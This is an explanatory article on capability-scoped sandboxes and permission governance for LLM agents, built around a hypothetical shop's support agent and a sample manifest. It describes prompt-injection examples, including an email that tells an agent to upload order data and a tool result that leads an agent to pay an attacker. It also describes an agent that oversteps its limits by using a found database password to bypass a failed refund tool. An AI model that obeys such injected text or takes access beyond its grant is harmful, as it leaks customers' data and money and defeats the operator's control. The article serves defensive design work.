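# Capability-scoped sandboxes for LLM agents and their governance at design time, at runtime and in audit

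## What a capability-scoped sandbox is

A capability-scoped sandbox is an execution environment that gives an AI agent only the files, network addresses, credentials and tools that its declared job needs. Software outside the language model enforces this limit, so it stays in place whatever text the model produces. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) uses the name for a bounded execution context around each of an agent's tools. The name is recent, but the reasoning comes from research on shared computers between the 1960s and the 1980s, when engineers first had to run programs they did not fully trust next to data they wanted to protect.

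### The agent loop and the rights it runs with

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An agent is an LLM run in a loop, in which it plans, calls tools and reads the results. The user states a task in ordinary language and the loop runs until the model's output marks the task as finished.

A tool call is one request by the agent to run a named function with given arguments. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. The model then emits a structured request, for instance the name of a refund function with an order number and an amount. The model cannot run the function itself, so an ordinary program, the host, reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues,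 2026) treats the tool call as the natural place to decide whether an action is permitted, because that is where a generated plan takes effect in the outside world. Tools that run scripts complicate this, because a single request can carry out as many operations as the script contains.

A hypothetical shop uses an agent to answer its customers. Each of the agent's five tools can do far more than the job requires if it runs with the shop owner's full rights.

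| Tool | What the job needs | What the owner's full rights add |
|---|---|---|
| Read emails | Messages in the support mailbox | Every mailbox in the company |
| Query orders | Reading orders and delivery dates | Changing or deleting any record |
| Run scripts | Calculations on exported tables | Reading any file on the machine, contacting any server |
| Issue refunds | Up to €50 on an existing order | Any amount, to any account |
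| Send replies | An answer to the customer who wrote | Mail to anyone, with any attachment |

The refund tool writes an entry into the orders database, and the shop's payment system then pays the refund. The agent therefore has to reach two services, the database and the mail server.

The easiest way to start such an agent is to launch it under the owner's account, and then every tool inherits all the rights in the right-hand column. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for rights that a program holds because of who started it and can use for any action it takes. The practice is common. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the marketplace of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, where a developer installs a third-party extension with one command and the extension runs with the agent's full system privileges.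 The extension's author doesn't have to declare what it will access. Early in 2026 the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious extensions among the 2,857 then on offer, 335 of them from one campaign that spread a credential stealer. A well-behaved model would not have helped much against these extensions.

The model can also cause harm itself, most simply by making a mistake. Suppose the support agent writes a script to remove duplicate rows from an exported table but accidentally points it at the live database. If the agent connects with the owner's password, the script deletes the rows and orders may be lost. A read-only password would make the script stop with an error before it deleted anything.

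In a prompt injection, an adversary puts text in material the agent reads to make it follow the adversary's instructions. For example, a customer's email might complain about a late parcel and then tell the assistant to export last month's orders and upload them to a certain address. The attack works because the owner's instructions and the customer's words both reach the model as text. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an old weakness of computers, which store code and data in the same memory, so data can end up running as code. In the paper's example, a user asks a travel agent program for a trip to Paris, a compromised flight-search tool returns a result with an instruction in its notes field, and the agent pays $500 to the attacker.

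A filter that removed every instruction from incoming material would make agents useless, because they learn to use tools by reading documentation, which is itself outside text that changes their behaviour. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise one issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which would please most users. According to the paper, this differs from an attack in where the prompting text came from and how far the task has shifted, and neither is easy for software to judge.

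The support agent could also cause harm without an attacker, by pursuing its task too far. If the refund tool fails, the agent may find the database password in a configuration file and write the refund to the database itself, because it was told to resolve the complaint. Surapani and colleagues connect such behaviour to training. Developers optimise models against measurable proxies for what they want, and models learn to satisfy the proxy while defeating its purpose. The researchers conclude that the limits on what an agent may do belong outside the component that training optimises. This seems right whether or not models have intentions.

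### Four older ideas

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, and each entry identified one object, such as a segment of memory, and the operations allowed on it, such as reading or writing. The computation could not use anything absent from the list. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* later defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to an object. For an agent, a capability is likewise the right to perform a particular kind of operation on a particular resource, such as reading the orders table. AI researchers usually use the word for a model's skill, which is a separate matter. An agent's scope is the full set of capabilities granted for a job.

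*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that classical capability systems trust a program to keep its own credentials and to pass on narrower ones when it delegates work. With an LLM agent, software around the model sets the scope instead, because a model that has just read a hostile email should not have that discretion.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, addressed a different problem, which was how to constrain a program so that it can send information to nobody except its caller. Suppose a customer gives confidential data to a service program written by someone else. Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from everything else the customer owns, but the service must see its input and may pass it to its author. Lampson pointed out that such a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike poor work, which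 shows in the service's output.

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. Useful programs have legitimate channels to the outside. His example was the bill for the service. The program's author must receive a copy, and the program can encode data in it. A strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but closing it completely requires the customer to determine what the bill contains. For the support agent, the equivalent channel is the reply email. A shop that dictated every reply would have no use for the agent, so this channel stays open and can leak much more than a few bits. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program, so a model can be confined without anyone understanding how it works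 inside.

The principle of least privilege is the best known of the four ideas. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in a passage reprinted by Shostack + Friends Blog (2005). Their main reason was that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse, which also helps auditors. A developer can work out which privileges a conventional program needs by reading its code. This is harder for an agent, because its steps are not fixed in code but depend on the request and on what it finds along the way.

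The confused deputy problem is that a trustworthy program can do harm with rights it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it because of the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

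The compiler's code contained no errors. Hardy considered making it check file names but rejected this because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. He concluded that the compiler drew authority from both the company and the user, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Capabilities solve this problem by having the company give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and the user supply one for the output file. Each capability both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so a user without rights to the billing records has no capability for them to give the compiler.

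An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler whenever it holds the shop's rights and reads a stranger's text. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's choices are probabilistic and that the hostile request arrives inside a document or email, whereas Hardy's user had to name a file explicitly. Hardy's remedy only partly fits agents, because a model refers to things by name, such as an order number or an email address, and the host program then acts with the shop's authority. Surapani and colleagues found no system in their review that enforces the capability discipline from the user's request through to the final tool. In practice, a scope reduces the damage a confused agent can do but may not make the agent any less confused.

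### From a wall to a job description

A capability-scoped sandbox gives a program access only to the resources its job requires. An ordinary sandbox is meant to keep a program from harming the machine it runs on, and it uses the same boundary for a game, a web page or an agent.

The hostile email about the late parcel shows the difference. Suppose the shop runs the agent's scripts in a container, a group of processes with its own view of the file system, but leaves the network open. The model follows the injected instruction, exports last month's orders and runs a script that uploads them to an attacker's server. The container has protected the host machine, and no file outside it has changed, but the attacker has the customers' addresses.

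Now the shop gives the container an egress allowlist, a list of network destinations the sandbox may contact, with two entries: the orders database and the mail service. The same script runs, but the upload fails no matter how the attacker has influenced the model. The database account can only read orders and add refund entries, so an injected command to delete the table also fails. The attacker can still use the channels the job requires. For example, a reply containing other customers' addresses could leave through the mail service unless another control limits recipients or content.

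There is some dispute over how narrow the scope should be. A scope fixed for the whole job lets the support agent read every order, because it may need any of them over a week, but answering a single email requires only one customer's orders. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, argue that rights should follow the current task and not the lifetime of a sandbox or session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. Scoping to the task protects more, but a person or program must work out what each task needs before the agent begins, and a mistake there stops legitimate work.

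A small test in *AgentCap* (2026), which presents a system for authorising agents at runtime, illustrates the gap between ambient and scoped rights. In one controlled scenario, ambient authority gave the agent eight capabilities for a task that required four. The system granted only those four and still authorised every legitimate action. In a separate prompt-injection scenario, ambient authority admitted all three malicious calls, and the system blocked all three. The paper attributes the second result to checks on workflow state and data origin, so it is not evidence that a shorter list of rights would have been enough. The system's developers also designed the scenarios, which show that the mechanism works as intended but provide little evidence of how often it would fail against an attacker who adapts.

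### Telling, hiding and making impossible

People use the word sandboxing for three quite different measures, and only one of them keeps its force when the model ignores its instructions.

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model its limits. The shop writes in the agent's instructions that it must never refund more than €50. Training can strengthen such rules, and Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces how often models propose forbidden actions. But the rule and the attack are both text that influences the model's output. Christodorescu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee statistical, and give the hypothetical example of a check that correctly refuses access 99% of the time. Anyone can email the shop's support address for free, so an attacker can keep trying. If each of 100 emails had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through would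 be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, though real attempts are not independent.

Hiding tools is a stronger measure, but it has limits. If the host program omits the refund tool from the list it shows the model, the model is less likely to request a refund. The model can still emit the name of an unlisted tool, from an old message or a guess, and the call may still run unless the host program refuses it. Hiding some tools also doesn't restrict what the others can do. Surapani and colleagues object to restricting the inventory alone because the arguments of a visible tool can do the damage. In the shop's case, a script that holds the owner's database password can write a refund entry without the refund tool.

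The remaining measure is to make the operation impossible for the agent. The refund function rejects any amount above €50, the database account has no delete permission, and the network blocks connections to unlisted destinations. Even a model that ignores every instruction gets an error. This works only to the extent that the enforcing software is correct and covers every route to the operation. For example, the script tool can bypass the refund cap if its database account can write refund entries directly, so the two tools need separate accounts. Lampson warned that the trusted part of a system has a surprisingly large number of channels to close.

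Even a correct boundary can enforce only distinctions that software can check. Surapani and colleagues call sandboxing necessary but incomplete, because it may stop a command that erases a disk but cannot determine whether a particular email falls within the user's task. Similarly, the shop can make a €51 refund impossible, but not a €40 refund to a customer whose parcel arrived on time, unless it can write a rule that separates such refunds from justified ones.

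## How controls are divided between design time, runtime and audit

The shop can limit its support agent at three times. Choosing the agent's tools and accounts before it starts is a design-time control. Software that can allow, refuse or hold each tool call while the agent works is a runtime control. Reading the records afterwards to find refunds that should not have gone out is an audit control. Different information is available at each stage. The person who writes the scope in March doesn't know what a customer will ask in June. The software that checks a refund in June can't determine whether the next fifty refunds will form a pattern. An auditor can see that pattern later, but can't stop payments that have already gone out.

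### The loop in AGENTSAFE

AGENTSAFE is an attempt to combine design-time, runtime and audit controls in one framework. Khan and colleagues at IBM started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks by cause and domain, and set out to turn its categories into controls that software can enforce. They argue that under existing governance, organisations certify a system once and then assume its behaviour stays acceptable. The framework has nine components, one for each letter of its name. Some work in more than one phase, so the table lists each component under its main phase.

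| Component | What it contributes | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic scope and capability profiling | A list of everything the agent can reach, with the risks | Design time |
| Guardrails | Sandboxes, policy rules, actions that need a person's approval | Written at design time, enforced at runtime |
| Evaluation | Tests of the guardrails before release | Design time |
| Enact and monitor | Comparison of live activity with policies and goals | Runtime |
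| Triage and interruptibility | Graduated containment, from slowing the agent to stopping it | Runtime |
| Socio-technical governance | Named responsibilities and a written safety argument | Design time |
| Attribution and auditability | Signed records, linked in a provenance graph | Written at runtime, read in audit |
| Fallbacks and recovery | Restricted modes, such as read-only, after an anomaly | Runtime |
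| Evidence and continuous improvement | Measurements and attack findings for the next revision | Audit |

The developer starts with the profile, using code, configuration files and documentation to list the tools and resources that the agent can reach at each step of its loop. Khan and colleagues divide this loop into planning, acting, observing and reflecting. A risk register then links each capability to the harms it could cause. The shop would record that the script tool can read exported tables and open network connections, along with the risk that customers' addresses leave the company.

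The developer turns the profile into a sandbox specification, which gives each tool its own access rules. The rules take effect through filters on system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), keys that work only for certain functions, or network allowlists. The specification must be machine-readable so that a program can compare it with the risk register. This is probably the most useful requirement in the framework, because the comparison can expose a permission with no recorded reason, such as a network destination someone added in a hurry.

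Once the agent is running, a conformance engine (a program that evaluates rules) compares its activity with the approved policies. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic agent may query only patients assigned to the clinician who asked. If it starts to query the whole database, a separate check for drift from the original goal halts it. These checks use the agent's goals, plans and stated confidence as well as its tool calls. The tool calls and their arguments are better evidence than the plans, because the model writes its own plans, and a hijacked model can write a harmless plan alongside a harmful call.

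The system signs each tool call and decision so auditors can detect later tampering. It also logs every version of the policies. An auditor examining a disputed refund from June can therefore see the rule that applied then, even if the shop replaced it in July.

These records then inform the next revision of the controls. Khan and colleagues add the findings of red teams, people who attack the system on its owner's behalf, to the bank of test scenarios, and use anomalies from live operation to adjust policy rules and guardrail settings. The profile may need revising too. Suppose the shop's records show forty blocked connections to a parcel carrier's website. The agent may have been trying to look up deliveries, in which case the shop should give it a narrow tracking tool, or injected emails may have been sending it there. In the framework, the sandbox specification is updated "dynamically"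 as capabilities evolve, but the description leaves open who must approve an update. A person should, because otherwise an attacker could widen the agent's scope by provoking enough blocked requests.

AGENTSAFE so far offers little evidence that such a loop makes agents safer, because it includes a validation plan but no results. The plan calls for 50 to 100 scenarios tailored to the agent. Evaluators would combine measures such as the share of prompt injections blocked and the share of data leaks detected into a single Risk Coverage Score. AGENTSAFE's most precise figures, a halt within 200 milliseconds with at least 99.9% reliability, are examples of what an operator might promise, not measured results.

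A test of the planned size could not confirm that promise either. If a control passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and showing 99.9% reliability would require about 3,000. Running the same hundred scenarios thirty times each would not be enough, because an attacker can choose a scenario that was not tested.

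### Deciding where a control belongs

AGENTSAFE accommodates most kinds of control but gives little guidance on where each belongs. In April 2026, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposed a method for deciding this. It starts from management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which require an organisation to assess risks and assign accountability. These standards define neither an agent's actions nor rules for them, so an organisation can comply while its agent runs without meaningful runtime control.

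The designer therefore rewrites each objective as a tuple, an ordered list with seven entries:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is the actor, x the kind of action, r the resource affected, φ the condition that must hold, δ the decision, ε the evidence to keep and o the person responsible for the control. For the refund cap, the support agent (a) may issue a refund (x) on an existing order (r) if the amount is at most €50 (φ). Software allows or refuses the call (δ) and writes a signed log entry (ε), and the head of customer service is responsible for the rule (o). "Treat customers fairly" can't be expressed this way, because nobody can write a φ that software could check before a given refund.

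Koch then scores how well the control suits runtime enforcement. Six criteria count:

- whether the harm must be stopped before it happens
- whether software can observe the relevant facts in advance
- how crisp the rule is
- how little human judgement it needs
- how hard a mistake is to undo
- how clearly the logs would show what the control did

A control that is a strong candidate for runtime must also be tolerable to use, because people bypass a check that delays every reply by an hour. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

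In a small deployment, where a control belongs depends on when the fact that decides it becomes available. If the answer is the same for every task, the shop can settle it before the agent runs. If the answer depends on something that arrives with the call, a runtime check has to settle it. Questions that can be answered only after many cases are complete belong in audit. Six controls on the support agent are divided as follows.

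| Control | What decides it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion of orders | The job never includes deletion | Design time |
| Scripts reach only the database and the mail service | The job needs the same two services every day | Design time |
| No refund above €50 | The amount arrives with the call | Runtime |
| Replies go only to the customer who wrote | The address arrives with the email | Runtime |
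| Refund for a "lost" parcel that the carrier lists as delivered | The facts conflict, and someone has to weigh them | Runtime, by a person |
| Similar complaints lead to similar refunds | Only a run of finished cases shows it | Audit |

A control placed at design time still has to take effect at runtime. The database must refuse the delete command when a script sends it. But the shop has already made that decision, so the database can enforce it without information about the customer or the email.

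The shop could have handled deletion at runtime instead, with a scanner that looks for delete commands in the agent's scripts. The scanner would have to recognise every way of writing a deletion, which is unnecessary if the agent's account lacks permission to delete. Koch makes the same point with a procurement agent that may order only from approved vendors. Checking the vendor's number against a list is much easier if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials.

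Published tests of runtime guardrails give the shop another reason to settle what it can early. In one test Koch cites, frontier models were less than 60% accurate at predicting what an action on a web page would lead to. In another, checks on each step cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, leaving about a third of them. Both tests concern guardrails that rely on a model's judgement, which is a far harder problem than comparing a refund with €50.

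The opposite mistake is to force a question of judgement into a runtime rule. In the procurement case, purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval, and software can enforce this because the amount is visible before the order goes out. The company also wants its ranking of suppliers to be fair, explainable and open to challenge. Koch gives this requirement a low rating for runtime enforcement and assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. If the shop tried to be fair by refusing every customer's third refund in a year, it would be measuring how often people complain, and would deny a refund to a customer who really lost three parcels.

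Koch describes the criteria as heuristic and reports no trial of the method, so it is unclear whether two engineers would sort the same controls the same way. They would most likely differ on the lost parcel. One engineer might trust the carrier's record and refuse automatically, while another might pay automatically below €20 because a person's time costs more.

### Which controls, and whose job

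The shop needs to know which controls to use as well as when each should act. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework addresses the first question. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) developed it at GovTech (the Singapore government's technology agency) and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and describe it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They wanted a procedure that a central governance team could apply to many agents without a custom assessment of each one.

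ARC's unit of analysis is what an agent can do on its own, such as running code, executing business transactions or sending official communications. This is broader than the sense of "capability" used so far, a right to a particular resource. ARC uses the broader unit because dozens of search tools allow much the same action, while a single code repository tool allows many different ones. Rules written for each tool would also soon be out of date.

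Each risk in ARC's register combines a source, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The source may be a capability, a component such as the model or its memory, or the design of the whole system. The failure may come from the agent itself, from outside manipulation or from a faulty tool. Each risk comes with controls at one of three levels. Level 0 controls are mandatory, organisations should adopt or adapt level 1 controls, and level 2 controls are for high-risk systems. Level 0 controls include running the agent's code in an isolated environment with the network blocked by default, and limiting access tokens to the minimum privileges required. User confirmation before any business transaction is level 1, so for small refunds the shop could use a lighter control instead, such as the €50 cap.

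To keep the list manageable, the organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood and drops those below a threshold it chooses. In Khoo and colleagues' example, a hypothetical research agent has 38 applicable risks. Thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood leave 10 risks, with 17 associated controls. A hypothetical coding agent keeps 25 of its 48 risks, partly because its more cautious owner set the likelihood threshold at 3. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the organisation's own scoring. The draft register in the paper lists only 46 risks, so the count of 48 presumably reflects another version. The researchers acknowledge that ARC lacks an empirical evaluation.

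ARC and Koch's method fit together fairly well. ARC would give the shop a list that mixes tests before release, approvals during operation and logs for later review, and the placement test would sort that list by phase. ARC alone handles the size of a permission poorly. An agent that can refund €50 and one that can refund €50,000 both have the business-transaction capability. ARC shows the difference only in the impact score, while a capability-scoped sandbox makes it explicit.

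Both frameworks also assume that one organisation is in charge. AGENTSAFE charts who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed within the deploying organisation, and ARC relies on the central governance team. In practice, an organisation probably buys its agent from one company and runs it on another's servers. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which draws on published practice at the leading AI developers, divides the work of applying least privilege among these parties.

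| Party | Its share of least privilege | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Scope permissions to the current task, rule some actions out entirely, build checks and rate limits on tools | The vendor builds a refund tool that accepts a cap |
| Deployer | Fit the scope to its own operations, decide what needs fresh authorisation, avoid excessive rights on the host machine | The shop sets the cap at €50 and creates the read-only account |
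| Cloud platform | Supply isolated environments with restricted files and network | The host provides a container that can enforce the allowlist |

The Consensus makes whoever controls the product the user sees responsible for enforcing isolation. That is the vendor if it runs the whole service, but if the shop installs an open-source agent on its own rented server, the shop and the cloud platform are responsible. This is sensible, because the developer of an open-source agent can't control how others install it, but it leaves much of the work to the party that may know least about security. In its advice for OpenClaw, which the companion report cites, Huawei Cloud warns deployers not to grant permissions with one click to save time.

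Gaps in controls can also arise between the parties. If the vendor's refund tool has no setting for a cap, the shop can't impose one inside the tool, no matter how clearly the Consensus assigns that job. The shop has to put its own check in front of the tool or refuse to connect it.

### What NIST and Singapore have issued

A small company can't negotiate such features with every vendor, so common standards would help. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for this work, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. It is meant to inform voluntary guidelines, according to the article itself, so the article overstates the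 launch when it describes it as the moment agent risk became a matter of regulatory compliance.

A related NIST project on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation comes closest to capability scoping. Its concept paper of February 2026 drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October NIST followed it with ten tenets, which Booth (2026) set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on the agency's cybersecurity blog. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. It also says that people should be involved when the stakes rise, and that the agent should leave a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter. The tenets therefore apply to design time, runtime and audit. NIST also holds that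 no single tenet stops a confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, and that doing so takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions.

The tenets are a blueprint, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide. Organisations cannot yet certify their agents against a finished NIST standard for agent authorisation.

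Singapore's guidance is more directly usable. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to back the limit with strong authentication and authorisation. It asks for a person's approval at defined checkpoints, triggered by high stakes, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour or limits that the user has set. It also asks for assurance after deployment that the system still works as expected. The authority's case study applying the framework to OpenClaw recommends running stop controls where the agent cannot tamper with them. A draft addendum on agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency gives similar advice on privileges. As of July 2026, however, the Consensus's contributors judged that none of the frameworks they compared, including Chinese and American ones, had yet made least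 privilege an enforceable regulation.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among AI security priorities. Some members of the research team work for companies that sell security assessments or tools for overseeing agents, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand their market. The ranking shows what a small group, some with a commercial interest, considers urgent, and it does not show which permission framework works.

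### When the scope changes during a task

A serious objection to dividing controls into phases is that it seems to assume the scope is complete before the agent starts, yet much of the guidance recommends changing the scope as the agent works. Under the Consensus, an agent's permissions change as its task evolves, and the contributors warn that their own lifecycle stages are not mutually exclusive. NIST raised the same difficulty in its concept paper when it asked whether authorisation policies should adapt in real time, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. If permissions change every few minutes, the scope set at design time may apply only for the first few minutes.

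A customer might write about order 1041 and mention that the shop sent a replacement under order 1067. The agent's scope for this email covers only order 1041, but it can't answer without order 1067. Software adds order 1067 to the scope, and the agent reads it and replies. This runtime change raises the question of what the shop decided beforehand.

The design sets an outer limit, which is the largest scope the agent may ever hold, and a rule for changing the scope within that limit. Here the limit includes reading any order but not deleting one. Under the rule, for example, the agent may read another order if it belongs to the customer who wrote. If M is the outer limit and Sₜ is the scope at time t, the design guarantees that Sₜ ⊆ M at every moment. Each change of scope is also an action, so it fits Koch's tuple, with "add an order to the scope" as the action and "same customer" as the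 condition. Software checks the condition at runtime, and the log records what was added and when, so that an auditor can find additions that nobody withdrew.

The phases therefore separate different kinds of decision, even when the decisions are made seconds apart. If the customer asks about a neighbour's order, the condition fails and the request goes to a person. If the agent needs something outside M, such as the right to change a delivery address, the shop has to revise the design, even if the agent is waiting.

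The reply depends on where the facts for the condition come from. The software must take the owner of order 1067 from the database, because the sender of an email can claim anything. The shop also cannot let the model judge whether the extra access is reasonable, because the model has read the same email.

The reply also works better for some agents than for others. The support agent has a narrow job, so M is small and rules out a lot. A general assistant that manages someone's email, calendar, files and bank account needs an M that covers nearly everything its owner can do. The distinction still holds, but the design-time limit excludes very little, so almost all of the protection has to come from runtime checks and audit.

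## Declaring what an agent may do

A permission manifest is a machine-readable file that lists the capabilities an agent may use. The shop has to write one before the support agent starts, when it knows little more than the agent's job, which is to answer customers' questions about their orders and refund small amounts when something went wrong. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares such a file with the permissions a phone app declares, which the user must grant before the app can use certain features or data.

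Few agents seem to have a declaration of what they may do. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, searched 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories and found explicit permissions in 31 of them, or about 0.5%. About a third of the files that configure automated jobs in the same collection had explicit permissions. Madatha calls the figure for agents indicative, because the search program did not handle the formats of the agent files well. Developers may also set limits elsewhere, for instance in a container.

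### From a job description to a risk register

The shop first lists the tools and the resources each one can reach. It should base this list on the tools' code and credentials, because a tool's description may leave things out. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, in which programs called MCP servers supply the tools. A server describes its tools' inputs and outputs but not the capabilities they need, so, as Bhardwaj points out, a server that offers to search files may also run shell commands. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the code of a maps tool that has a harmless-looking description but builds a different network address while running and sends its requests there.

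The next step is to fill in the risk register. One row comes from Khan and colleagues' sample register for their hospital's diagnostic agent, with limits taken from their description of the agent's guardrails. The other rows apply the same pattern to the shop.

| Capability | Risk | How it could happen | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: access patient records | Covert data exfiltration | The agent leaks identifiable data while summarising a case history | Read-only access, and keys that open only de-identified data |
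| Shop: read emails | Prompt injection | A hostile email steers the agent's other tools | Support mailbox only |
| Shop: query orders | Customers' data leave the company | A reply to one customer contains another's address | No payment details, and few orders per query |
| Shop: run scripts | Customers' data leave the company | A script uploads an exported table | No network connection |
| Shop: issue refunds | Loss of money | A customer claims that a delivered parcel was lost | €50 per refund |
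| Shop: send replies | Customers' data leave the company | The agent writes to an attacker's address | Only the customer who wrote |

Writing the limit next to the harm makes it easier to notice when the limit addresses the wrong problem. Read-only access keeps the hospital's agent from altering a record, but the harm in that row is a leak, and an agent can leak whatever it can read. De-identifying the data addresses the leak, provided that software outside the agent holds the key linking codes to names. Restricting the shop's agent to the support mailbox does little against prompt injection, because hostile emails arrive in that mailbox. The shop can't remove this risk without stopping the agent from doing its job, so the register should list it as a remaining risk.

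The shop then removes any permissions the job doesn't need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists typical excess permissions, such as letting a tool for summarising emails also delete and send them. The shop checks its own tools one at a time and finds that its scripts don't need network access. The agent has to reach the database and the mail service, but the scripts need neither, because the query tool saves exported tables in a folder for them. Cutting the scripts off from the network also stops them from bypassing the reply tool's address check and emailing anyone directly through the mail service.

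For the capabilities that remain, the shop sets limits that software can check. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which concerns files that websites publish for visiting agents, separates rules about resources from rules about actions. A ban on clicking the "Post" button is a resource rule, which the program that operates the browser can enforce reliably. A ban on impersonating an administrator is an action rule that covers many possible behaviours and depends on the agent's goal, so it serves as guidance from the site's owner and doesn't block anything. "Refund only deserving customers" would be an action rule in the shop's manifest.

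Finally, someone other than the manifest's author should review it, and the organization should repeat the review at intervals. *MCP-38* describes how permissions accumulate because new features add them and nobody withdraws them when a feature disappears. The organization can check its logs for capabilities that the agent hasn't used in three months and ask whether the job still needs them. Auditors can also compare the written scope with the logs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, values declared intentions for this reason in a draft framework, since permanent broad access leaves no record of what the agent was supposed to do.

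### Five levels of scope

A list of permitted tools is the coarsest way to express a scope. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a developer can apply least privilege.

The tool inventory determines which tools the model sees. The support agent has five, and none is for editing the shop's website.

At the invocation level, the question is whether the current step needs the tool. An email that asks for a delivery date gives no reason to issue a refund, although refunds are part of the job. *AgentCap* partly addresses this by requiring the agent to declare an intent with each request. The developer's policy lists the intents for which each capability is available, so a token issued for one purpose can't serve another. However, the declaration comes from the agent, so a hijacked model can declare any intent on the list.

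Limits on arguments restrict the details of a call, such as its recipient, file path or amount. The €50 cap is one such limit. Standard access tokens often lack these limits. Surapani and colleagues give the example of the permission email.send, which doesn't specify whom the agent may write to or about what.

The data level concerns how much a tool returns to the model. The query tool can save a table of 10,000 orders for a script to count while showing the model at most 20. The shop must also limit what scripts can print, or a script could print the whole table. Even then, an agent that makes 500 queries can collect as much as one large query would have returned.

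The delegation level applies when the agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, another model running in its own loop. Surapani and colleagues argue that a sub-agent asked to summarise something should not inherit the right to write. Bhardwaj expresses the minimum requirement as

D(child) ⊆ D(parent)

where D is the set of declared capabilities. Along a chain of sub-agents, authority can therefore shrink or stay the same but never grow. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, applies a similar rule to manifests, so that every manifest derived from the original keeps or narrows its limits. But a sub-agent that inherits everything also satisfies the rule, because a set is a subset of itself. Somebody still has to decide what the smaller job requires.

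### The support agent's manifest

For the fields of a manifest, the shop can start from an example in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems. It contains a tool's identity and version, its operations with typed parameters, the permissions it requests, a time limit and the publisher's signature. The paper offers it as an illustration and warns against deploying it as it stands. It is also a manifest for a single tool, written by the tool's publisher, whereas the shop has to declare what its agent may do with all five. A short version could look like this:

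```
agent: support-agent
version: 3
owner: head of customer service
review_by: 2026-12-31
tools:
  read_emails:
    mailbox: support
  query_orders:
    access: read
    fields: [number, items, status, delivery_date, address]
    max_orders_shown: 20
  run_scripts:
    read: exports/
    write: work/
    network: none
    max_output_kb: 2
  issue_refunds:
    access: add_entry
    order: must_exist
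    max_eur: 50
  send_replies:
    recipients: [customer_who_wrote]
sub_agents: none
default: refuse
```

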